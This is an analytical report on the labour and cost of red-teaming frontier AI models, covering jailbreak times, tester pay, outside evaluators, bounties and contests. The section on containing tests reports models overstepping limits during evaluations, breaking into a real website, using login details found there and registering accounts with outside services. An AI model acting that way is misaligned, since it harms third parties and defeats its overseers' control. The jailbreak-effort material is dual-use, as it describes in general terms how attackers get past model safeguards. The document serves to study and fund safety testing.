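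A campaign can also use a lot of labour without producing anything that counts as a finding. In an experiment that OpenAI called "red teaming", people without training in biology took hour-long quizzes about producing biological weapons, once with ChatGPT agent and once with only a search engine and other ordinary resources. Their scores were not much higher with the agent. OpenAI reports 167 quiz results, which suggests about 84 people took part. It had asked them to spend at least a day getting to know the product beforehand. If that meant eight hours each, the experiment took an estimated 840 hours, more than twice as many as the GPT-5 campaign with the 19 biologists.

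### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

Some testers report how long they took to reach a first success, usually a universal jailbreak. This avoids the problem of counting reports of different quality.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks the model carries out over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. Private testers also attacked GPT-5.5's cyber and biological safeguards. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had verified from those campaigns, but it does not report how many hours the testers spent. OpenAI also gave no expert hours when it described the outside jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra five months later.

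AISI has published several other red-teaming times. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the times for two leading systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that month by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), gives further figures for different kinds of request and different developers.

| System tested | Kind of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
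| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from less protected developers | Not stated | About 30 minutes |
| Recent models from better protected developers | Not stated | About 5 hours |
| A well-defended model | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| A well-defended model | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 hours |

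AISI doesn't name the systems in its own comparisons, so some rows may describe the same test. Even so, the time an expert needed to break a system ranged from minutes to a full working day.

Professional red-teamers worked these hours, often with help that a criminal wouldn't have. For AISI's work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguard prototypes, internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would slow down a real attacker considerably. When OpenAI sent two days of the ChatGPT agent testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, the process flagged all the active testers for review and staff banned their accounts. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack.

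Because of this help, expert hours understate the test's cost to the developer. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI and sent technical staff to the regular meetings, but does not say how much staff time this took. A six-hour jailbreak could easily require more hours from the developer's staff than from the tester.

### Whether stronger safeguards raise the hours needed

The rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours is the clearest evidence that they do. In the first test, the expert only had to find and apply a public weakness, whereas the second required a new attack. AISI links the progress to extra layers of protection that several companies had added, such as real-time monitoring, and to their greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

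Davies's comparison of request types is useful because it holds the model constant. A jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse, where developers had put most of their effort, and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The subject may explain part of that gap, since AISI notes that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying honest users. AISI also thought that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger between May and August 2025. By August, a universal attack needed sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms while the expert was developing it.

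GPT-5.5 is the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest set of safeguards to date, yet AISI needed only six hours to get past them, slightly less than for the better-defended system in its 2025 comparison. This doesn't show that safeguards got weaker, because AISI was testing safeguards against cyberattack, which have to let more through since a defender's legitimate request can look just like an attacker's. The testers had also had another year of practice, and their greater speed could have hidden an improvement in the defences.

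Automation further complicates the comparison. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique could reduce the expert time per jailbreak even if safeguards are as strong as before. Any comparison would then have to divide the hours spent building the program among all the systems it breaks.

Luck matters too, because each time in the table seems to come from a single search. Suppose that two systems are equally hard to break and that success comes at random, at a steady rate. The chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then 1 in *r* + 1. For a fortyfold difference this is 1 in 41, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours. It is 1 in 11 for the tenfold gap between developers. The difference between six and seven hours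 could be pure chance. (The model is crude, not least because looking up a public weakness is hardly a random search.)

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. In AISI's view, robustness depends on how much effort and money the developer puts into defence. If so, the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak won't automatically rise from one release to the next.

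Stronger safeguards may also reduce serious findings much more than minor ones. GPT-5 had several layers of protection, but the biologists still filed a report every eight hours, because a monitor that blocks dangerous answers doesn't stop the underlying model from writing them. The monitor did make most of those reports less important. OpenAI describes a similar result for GPT-5.5. Persistent experts could still get the model to fail on biology, but a second system caught the serious cases.

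This makes it risky for a developer to fix a campaign's hours in advance. Forty hours of expert time would probably be enough to find several universal jailbreaks in a system that takes an average of seven hours to break. If better safeguards raised that average to 70 hours, the same campaign would have an estimated chance of more than half of finding nothing, again assuming that success comes at a steady rate. The developer could not tell from that result whether its system was unbreakable or would have been broken with another week of testing.

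## Who does the work and how they are paid

Developers staff red-teaming campaigns in five ways: they keep individual experts on call, buy hours from data-work vendors, hire specialist firms and nonprofits, work with government institutes, and use their own employees, who also have to manage the outside testers. OpenAI used at least four of these to test GPT-5. Donations or public money fund some testers, so part of the cost never appears in a developer's accounts.

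### Experts on call

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool it could draw on at any stage of a model's development. Until then it had recruited a new group before each major release. OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, law, anthropology and child safety, and did not require technical skill or experience with AI.

OpenAI pays members of its Red Teaming Network for the time they spend on a project. They must sign a confidentiality agreement, which may last indefinitely. OpenAI chooses members for each project by how well they fit it and looks for new perspectives in later campaigns, so members can't count on regular work. Each member agrees their hours with OpenAI, which said that as little as five hours in a year would be useful.

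This arrangement gives OpenAI access to many kinds of expertise at low cost, since it promises members no pay between projects. But people who test so rarely have to learn the product and the rules each time. If a member works five hours a year and spends one of them reading instructions, only four are left for testing.

It is unclear whether the network still runs in this form. Applications closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI said it might open another round "in the near future", but its page for the network still listed applications as closed in November 2026. OpenAI continued to use the network after recruitment closed. *Early access for safety testing* listed it as part of the company's testing in December 2024, and 16 members tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI also cites the network in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which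 companies describe their safety practices, but its example there is GPT-4o, from 2024. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the dedicated jailbreak testing to four organisations. My best guess is that the pool still exists, takes new people by invitation and does a smaller share of the work than it used to.

The best evidence on hourly pay predates OpenAI's red-teaming network. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported for the Financial Times on interviews with more than a dozen of GPT-4's testers. Most earned about $100 an hour. Each worked 10 to 40 hours over several months, which at that rate comes to $1,000 to $4,000 per person.

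A group of 50 outside testers would have spent an estimated 500 to 2,000 hours on GPT-4 and been paid $50,000 to $200,000 in total. Outside testers spent roughly two and a half to ten times as many hours on GPT-5, even by the lower of OpenAI's two totals.

The $100 figure is weak evidence for what an expert costs today. It describes work done in 2022, it comes from about a quarter of the group, and the minority who were not paid that rate may have earned more, less or nothing. Murgia's interviewees included a professor of chemical engineering, a lawyer in Nairobi, an English instructor at a community college and two doctoral researchers, but she gives only one approximate rate, so we can't tell whether OpenAI paid more for rarer skills. Sherwood News, which interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's models, also describes teams of dozens of paid experts, so paying testers seems to have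 been normal.

At $100 an hour, the 380 hours that 19 biologists spent on GPT-5 would have cost $38,000. If biologists with doctorates could charge twice that by 2025, which is a guess, the total would still have been $76,000.

### Data-work vendors

Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people to write, rate and correct material for AI developers. When a developer uses such a vendor for red teaming, it signs one contract with the vendor, which finds and pays the workers. Job listings show what the workers earn, but the developer pays the vendor's fee, which also has to cover recruitment, management and profit. Estimates based on advertised wages will therefore understate a campaign's cost.

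Vendors are most useful when a campaign needs many people but little specialist knowledge, such as when checking whether a model refuses the same requests in dozens of languages. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes growing efforts to move red teaming from employees to such vendors, often overseas. It cites an early Anthropic project in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers were told to "make the AI behave badly" and then judged the answers for harm themselves.

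They object that outsourced work becomes hard to trace. When a company splits a job into small pieces and spreads them across workers in many countries, those workers have more trouble asserting labour protections, less job security and little chance of advancement. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, though they used no internal Microsoft information. They base their argument on the history of social media moderation and their own earlier studies, and they don't measure how common these conditions are among red teamers.

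Developers haven't made red-teamers' pay easy to measure. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero for disclosing how its data workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. Data workers here are the people who produce data for OpenAI's models, and they may or may not include vendor staff who red-team those models.

### Specialist firms and nonprofits

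OpenAI says it offers compensation to every outside organisation that assesses its models, and that some decline it. Those that accept may get money, free or subsidised use of the models, or both. OpenAI says this compensation never depends on the results.

The sample contract clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 help explain why prices are hard to find. They make the contract's terms confidential, so a firm that has signed such a clause can't publish what it charges. The firm may use its results for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first review the publication and approve it in writing. One of the clauses ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

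OpenAI sets stricter terms for results from unreleased models, and it counts every unreleased version or snapshot as one. A firm that tested an early checkpoint may therefore need permission to publish its findings even after the finished model has been released. OpenAI wrote these terms for assessors, whom it distinguishes from red teamers, but it seems unlikely to give looser terms to people who look for jailbreaks.

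Two of the best-known evaluators have taken opposite positions on payment. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, charges clients "fair market value", according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

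Apollo Research has not always relied on fees. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a $2,178,700 grant from that charitable funder. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated public purpose but can make a profit. It also builds tools for monitoring AI agents and wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Those customers could include a developer whose models Apollo evaluates, which would give the two a second commercial tie.

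METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, takes no money from AI companies. This includes payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers.

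*AI evaluation and safety research*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, puts METR's new funding commitments at about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. Only a small part of that money could count as a cost of red teaming, because most of METR's work is measurement and investigation. But such funding means an assessment can take a lot of skilled labour while the developer pays only for computing and the time of the staff who assist.

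Developers also hire commercial security firms. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI plans to have specialist organisations attack its cyber defences "end-to-end", as a well-funded adversary would. These firms have to pay for management, equipment and idle time between contracts, so they will normally charge well above what their testers earn per hour.

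### Government institutes

CAISI and AISI, the American and British government institutes, test OpenAI's models under agreements that OpenAI describes as voluntary. Taxpayers pay the institutes' staff, and OpenAI provides access, custom versions of its systems and some of its engineers' time.

Public institutes did some of the most skilled work in GPT-5's testing, which affects any estimate of cost. A developer would have to buy similar expertise or go without if its country had no such institute or the institutes had no time for it. Public money also reaches private evaluators, since METR lists AISI among its funders.

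An institute doesn't need the developer's fee, so it has less reason than a contractor to keep the developer happy. But it still needs the developer's consent, and under a voluntary agreement the company can presumably offer less access next time. An institute that wants to see the next model has to consider that.

### The developer's own staff

Outside testers need someone to organise their work, and at OpenAI much of this falls to one senior person. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* job, listed in June 2026, involves shaping the tests, finding outside experts, reviewing the quality of their reports, turning findings into work for other teams and managing OpenAI's biology bounties. OpenAI asked for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks and offered $158,400 to $320,000 a year, plus shares.

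In August 2026, OpenAI advertised a *Research Program Manager* job, designing and running red-teaming campaigns and other experiments, with a salary of $239,000 to $328,000. Its 2025 listing for a *Novel Abuse Testing Specialist* offered $220,000 to $320,000 for attacking products after launch. That salary isn't a pre-release cost, but the job requires similar skills.

The table puts these figures on one scale. The hourly values for staff assume an 1,800-hour working year and leave out shares, benefits and office costs.

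| Work | Date of figure | Published pay | Per hour (estimate for staff) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts on GPT-4 | April 2023 | About $100 an hour | $100 | A dozen or so interviews about work in 2022 |
| In-house biology lead | June 2026 | $158,400–$320,000 a year | $88–$178 | Advertised range, and bounties are part of the job |
| In-house campaign manager | August 2026 | $239,000–$328,000 a year | $133–$182 | Advertised range, and red teaming is only part of the job |
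| In-house abuse tester | July 2025 | $220,000–$320,000 a year | $122–$178 | Expired listing for work after launch |

Skilled red-teaming labour costs roughly $90 to $180 an hour, based on figures from one company. Crowd work presumably costs less, and hiring a firm would cost more.

Outside experts aren't obviously cheaper per hour than employees, but the developer pays them only for the hours they work on a campaign. At $100 an hour, the biologists' GPT-5 campaign would have cost about a sixth of one in-house specialist's mid-range annual salary, and it brought in 19 people with different training. The developer still needs the specialist to decide which of the 46 reports are dangerous. For a small campaign, that employee may cost more than all the testers together.

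### Disturbing material and the power to refuse

Murgia's interviewees included Paul Röttger, a researcher on online hate. Sifted describes how he asked GPT-4 for terrorist recruitment messages, advice on self-harm and graphic violence, reported the responses, and tried again after OpenAI had worked on the problem. Testers who are better at this work see more harmful material.

Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming with content moderation, where workers have developed post-traumatic stress and sued their employers. They argue that red teaming adds a harm of its own, because testers have to imagine being a harasser or trafficker and work out a plan, whereas moderators judge what other people have written. They worry about "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code, and compare testers to undercover police who lose their sense of who they are. They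 acknowledge that there is little empirical research on red teamers, and how often these harms occur is unknown. A biologist who spends 20 hours checking laboratory protocols is probably at much lower risk than someone who spends months testing prompts about child abuse.

How easily a tester can refuse work depends on the contract. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees have job security but may be unable to turn down a red-teaming request, and a confidentiality agreement may bar them from raising concerns in public. Members of OpenAI's network can accept fewer hours. Vendor workers probably find it hardest to refuse, because those paid by the task lose income with each one they decline.

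Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support for testers. Companies and organisers have also proposed warnings before sensitive material, the right to opt out, regular breaks, mood checks, and letting testers choose subjects they can tolerate. Anthropic consulted online safety specialists when it designed protections for its crowdworkers.

Gillespie and colleagues doubt that such measures work as well as organisers think. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at DEF CON in 2023, and the organisers took it as a good sign that nobody used the on-call therapists. But people may need help and not ask for it because of stigma or fear for their jobs. Monitoring testers' mood can also turn into surveillance. The researchers think contact with others who do the same work may be among the most effective protections, but strict confidentiality makes such contact harder.

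Most of the cost of these protections is paid time. A ten-minute break in every hour would add a fifth to the hours a developer pays for. In its advertisement for the biosafety job, OpenAI instead lists resilience among the qualities it wants in an applicant.

Gillespie and colleagues also say that companies often compensate outside experts with prestige, free model use or job prospects "rather than dollars". Murgia's interviews show that most of GPT-4's testers received a respectable consultant's rate. Non-cash compensation may be more common in smaller exercises. The DEF CON volunteers, for instance, were unpaid, though such an event still takes a lot of work to organise.

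### Whether payment compromises a tester

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason not to upset that developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results addresses only part of this problem, because an evaluator can be paid in full for a damning report and still not get another contract.

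Without fees, testing is open mainly to people supported by a university, a public employer or a donor. Apollo argues that evaluators need fair compensation if they are to become a lasting profession like those in older industries. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model".

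Relying on donations also causes problems. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, the head of METR, wrote that fundraising limits whom it can hire, especially given what AI companies now pay. She also acknowledged that METR isn't immune from conflicting incentives, citing the free model access it gets from developers. A company could hurt METR by withdrawing that access, just as it could hurt Apollo by withdrawing a contract. An evaluator that refuses fees therefore still depends on developers for access, which may matter more than the money because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

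The objection seems to me less serious for red teamers hunting jailbreaks than for assessors. An assessor's client usually hopes to hear that a model is safe, whereas a red teamer's client is paying to find failures and may think a tester who finds none was a waste of money. Testers paid by the hour could then be tempted to report many trivial problems, but they would still have little reason to hide a serious one. The temptation to stay silent comes later, when the developer has a launch date and the tester wants to publish, and the developer's right to approve publications then matters more than the fee.

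### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In 2026 some developers began to bring outside evaluators into the company for longer periods. In an early case, described in a review published in March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That is about 120 hours if the person worked full time.

In September, Anthropic publicly promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

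Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding outside evaluators within AI companies. Outside evaluators have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which a tester can't examine by talking to the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator and usually charges for its work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or their findings don't affect decisions.

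Anthropic's first choice shows how hard it is to keep evaluators financially independent of the laboratories they assess. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic had picked the consulting company Accenture and would pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead it. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, and acknowledged that there were no settled standards for access, reporting or payment.

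OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. Apollo's part involves a team of six for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 3,600 hours, not far below the lower total for all of GPT-5's red teaming. At the staff rates in the table, the labour would cost an estimated $320,000 to $650,000 before overheads.

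Those hours shouldn't simply be added to a red-teaming budget, because an embedded evaluator may spend most of them reading records, interviewing staff and checking the company's claims, which is closer to an audit. METR spent its three weeks at Anthropic on actual red teaming, but it targeted the company's monitoring rather than a model about to be released.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

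### Who has to contain the test

Outsourced cyber testing became riskier in the summer of 2026. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) described two cases in which models acted outside the limits of a test that another organisation was running.

One incident occurred at the security company Irregular, which had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so a model broke into the real site and used login details it found there. Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards and started an audit.

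In the other case, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had named the networks they could attack but hadn't explained how they could use the open internet. AISI later identified 19 events that went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with real outside services, among other things. The evaluation began on July 25. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, contained the activity within about an hour, and told OpenAI on August 3.

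OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. The review was to cover how OpenAI agrees on a test's scope, when it permits internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, login details, monitoring and stopping a test. OpenAI also wanted clearer rules on reporting incidents, which seems reasonable given the six days between AISI's discovery and its message. It announced no new contract terms then, so it is unclear how far these expectations have become binding.

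Containment takes labour that a count of tester-hours leaves out. If the tester has to keep one person watching a ten-day cyber evaluation around the clock, that adds 240 hours, or $24,000 at $100 an hour, even if the models do nothing wrong. A commercial firm can include this in its price. A nonprofit that refuses payment has to find the money elsewhere, and taxpayers cover the cost for a government institute.

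## Prizes and public competitions as an alternative to hourly pay

Developers can also pay outside testers through bounties. They announce what counts as a success and how much they will pay for it, and testers decide how long to look. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered bounties for universal jailbreaks, with top prizes of $15,000 to $50,000. In the two contests where Anthropic disclosed both payouts and hours, it paid about $15 to $20 per hour of testers' time, compared with about $100 per hour for most of the outside experts who tested GPT-4.

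### Who bears the risk of finding nothing

If a hundred testers each spend 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak at $100 an hour, the developer owes them $400,000 whether or not they find one. If it instead offers $25,000 to the first person who succeeds, it owes $25,000 if someone does and no prize money if the safeguards hold. The testers still work 4,000 hours, so they earn at most $6.25 an hour on average, and at least 99 of them get nothing.

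A tester's expected hourly pay is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning, divided by the hours worked. To expect $100 an hour from those 40 hours, a tester would need a 16% chance of winning, and at most six people can have odds that good for a single prize. The others must enter for some other reason, such as curiosity, reputation or overconfidence about winning. Anthropic offered no prize for the first two days of the public contest it opened in February 2025, and people still took part.

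Under a bounty, the developer pays more when its safeguards are weaker. A negative result therefore costs little, but how informative it is depends on how much effort testers put in, which the developer can't dictate or easily measure. In its first classifier bounty, Anthropic paid testers $50 per survey response to find out how long they had worked.

### Two contests with known hours and payouts

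Both contests tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, models that screen a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic announced the earlier contest as a test of safeguards it had not yet deployed, and ran it through HackerOne, which manages bounty programmes.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied to its red-teaming competition, and about 183 took an active part. Most of those invited had some experience of jailbreaking. Participants tried to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers their method obtained. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a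 typical answer from an unguarded model. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with one method.

In the second contest, a week-long public demonstration described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), anyone could attack an updated version of the system, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid both prizes and added $25,000 for the other two entrants.

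| | First bounty (2024) | Public demonstration (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Hours (Anthropic's estimates) | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| What Anthropic paid testers | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Payment per hour (arithmetic) | About $20 | About $15 |
| Successes | 85 eligible reports, none universal | 4 full passes, 1 universal |
| Payment per eligible report or full pass (arithmetic) | About $1,100 | $13,750 |
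| The same hours at $100 (estimate) | $472,000 | $370,000 |

Anthropic paid between a fifth and a seventh of what the same hours would have cost at the GPT-4 testers' rate. But the hours are uncertain, and for the bounty Sharma and colleagues give a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, or $13 to $29 an hour. They calibrated the estimate on testers' own reports, which may be too high. The bottom row also probably overstates the market value of the work, because many participants were hobbyists.

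A developer could have replaced the bounty without buying 4,720 expert hours. For the same $95,000, Anthropic could have hired specialists for 950 hours at $100 an hour, though it is unclear which approach would have found more. As a rough comparison of cost per finding, nine of the bounty reports answered more than six of the ten questions, at about $10,600 each. If OpenAI paid its 19 biologists $100 an hour to test GPT-5, it spent about $830 per report and $12,700 for each report with practically useful information.

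The costs per finding are therefore similar, although the contest paid only a fifth as much per hour. This may be a coincidence, because the two companies tested different systems and had different standards for a serious finding. Anthropic's prototype was also unusually strict and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Still, these figures don't show that a contest produces findings more cheaply than hourly pay.

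### Later bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a bounty on updated classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later raised the maximum to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system that bounty hunters attacked. The paper classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

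| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Attempts per finding (arithmetic) | Answered all eight questions | Time to discovery, as reported by finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| Answers checked alongside requests | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Two-stage checking | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
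| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 30 hours |

The person who broke the final version reported spending 30 hours, but its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. The other roughly 1,700 hours produced no high-risk finding and would have cost about $170,000 at $100 an hour. A successful tester's hours therefore understate the labour a developer needs, because they leave out the time of everyone who failed.

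Cunningham and colleagues don't give the total payout. If the finding on the final version had earned the full $35,000, which is unlikely because the finding wasn't universal, that prize would have come to $20 for each hour the group worked. An individual who won $25,000 for 27 hours' work would have earned far more, about $930 an hour.

Findings this rare are also weak evidence that one version is safer than another. If the final version had been as easy to break as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would have had about a 50% chance of producing at most one high-risk finding, assuming successes occur at random. The evidence of improvement over the oldest version is stronger, since the same calculation gives a chance of about 12%.

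### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI opened a biology bounty for ChatGPT agent in 2025, after deploying it. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several different jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had the same prizes. Testing started on September 16, 40 days after GPT-5's release.

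The 2026 programmes pay more for a task that seems smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) initially offered $25,000 for answers to five questions and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and made the programme permanent and private. This raised the prize per question for GPT-5.5 from $5,000 to $10,000, compared with $2,500 for GPT-5. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27.

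OpenAI didn't give a reason for the higher prize. Jailbreaks may have become harder to find, OpenAI may have had more to lose from them, or too few good testers may have been applying. At $100 an hour, $50,000 would pay for 500 hours of work, more than the 380 hours that the biologists spent on GPT-5.

These sums are offers, so they can't be used to calculate dollars per finding. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI's two main prizes total $35,000 per programme. OpenAI may also make smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

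In August 2025, OpenAI offered much more money, a $500,000 prize fund, for previously unreported safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. At $100 an hour, this would pay for 5,000 hours of work, about the same as the lower of OpenAI's two totals for all of GPT-5's red teaming.

### The Gray Swan contest on GPT-5

In the GPT-5 contest on Gray Swan's online arena, entrants made 28,367 attempts to get dangerous biological information and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, about one for every 102 attempts, according to OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't say how many people entered, how many hours they spent or how much prize money was offered.

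Testers in Anthropic's contests made roughly 80 to 115 attempts an hour. If the Gray Swan entrants worked at the same pace, they spent about 250 to 350 hours, or around an hour per report, compared with eight for OpenAI's contracted biologists. But this guess would be far too low if Gray Swan counted a whole conversation as one attempt.

OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each of the six types of jailbreak reported. Its generation monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two had been marked incorrectly, so none would have defeated the whole system. Successful Gray Swan reports were hundreds of times more frequent than high-risk findings in Anthropic's bounties, mostly because the standards were so different. A Gray Swan report could succeed without getting past the monitor, whereas an Anthropic tester had to get past the classifiers on at least six questions.

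### Which contests belong in a launch budget

The Gray Swan contest is the clearest example of a pre-release cost, because OpenAI reported the results in the GPT-5 system card, which it published at launch. OpenAI's own bounties mostly paid people to find what earlier testing had missed, so they are part of the cost of running a live service.

| Contest | Timing | Top prize | Part of a launch budget? |
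|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | Model public, safeguards not deployed | $15,000 | Partly |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | Model public, safeguards not deployed | $20,000 | Partly |
| Anthropic's bounty with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early access to updated safeguards | $25,000 | Partly |
| Gray Swan, GPT-5 | Before release | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | After release | $25,000 | No |
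| OpenAI, GPT-5 | After release | $25,000 | No |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b | After release | $500,000 fund | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Applications from April 23, 2026 | $25,000, then $50,000 | Probably not |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards | Continuous | $50,000 | Probably not |

Anthropic's contests are harder to classify because they tested safeguards rather than a new model. A classifier can protect several models in turn, so assigning the full $150,000 from the two contests to one launch would overstate that launch's cost. The cost would be $37,500 per launch if the work had served a hypothetical four launches.

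Anthropic also runs a standing bounty programme, mainly for jailbreaks of systems it has already deployed. The programme occasionally includes tests of classifiers that Anthropic hopes to launch, so its total yearly cost would combine testing before and after deployment.

### Breadth, expertise and the cost of judging

The best argument for a contest is that it attracts people the developer wouldn't have thought to hire. In Anthropic's demonstration, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. A small contracted team might have run out of budget or ideas by then. The 183 testers in the earlier bounty had found no universal jailbreak in two months, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the demonstration's classifiers refused far fewer harmless requests and its automatic marker gave entrants much faster feedback.

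A contest can miss flaws that skilled attackers find, even when it draws many attempts. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts against Anthropic's two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the system's safety.

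Paying for results also encourages testers to exploit the way results are judged. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful entrants in the first bounty had mainly exploited the marking scheme. Their answers contained the expected terms and plenty of technical detail, but were often much less useful to an attacker than answers from a model without safeguards. Some of the $95,000 therefore went to answers that scored well without providing dangerous information. A biologist paid by the hour has less reason to exploit a marking scheme, and can say whether an answer would work in a laboratory.

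Few people can make that judgement about biological weapons, and a public contest is poorly suited to reaching them. OpenAI invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk to apply for its GPT-5 bounty, so applicants did not need a biologist's training. A specialist who can reliably earn $100 an hour also gives up more than a hobbyist by competing for an uncertain prize.

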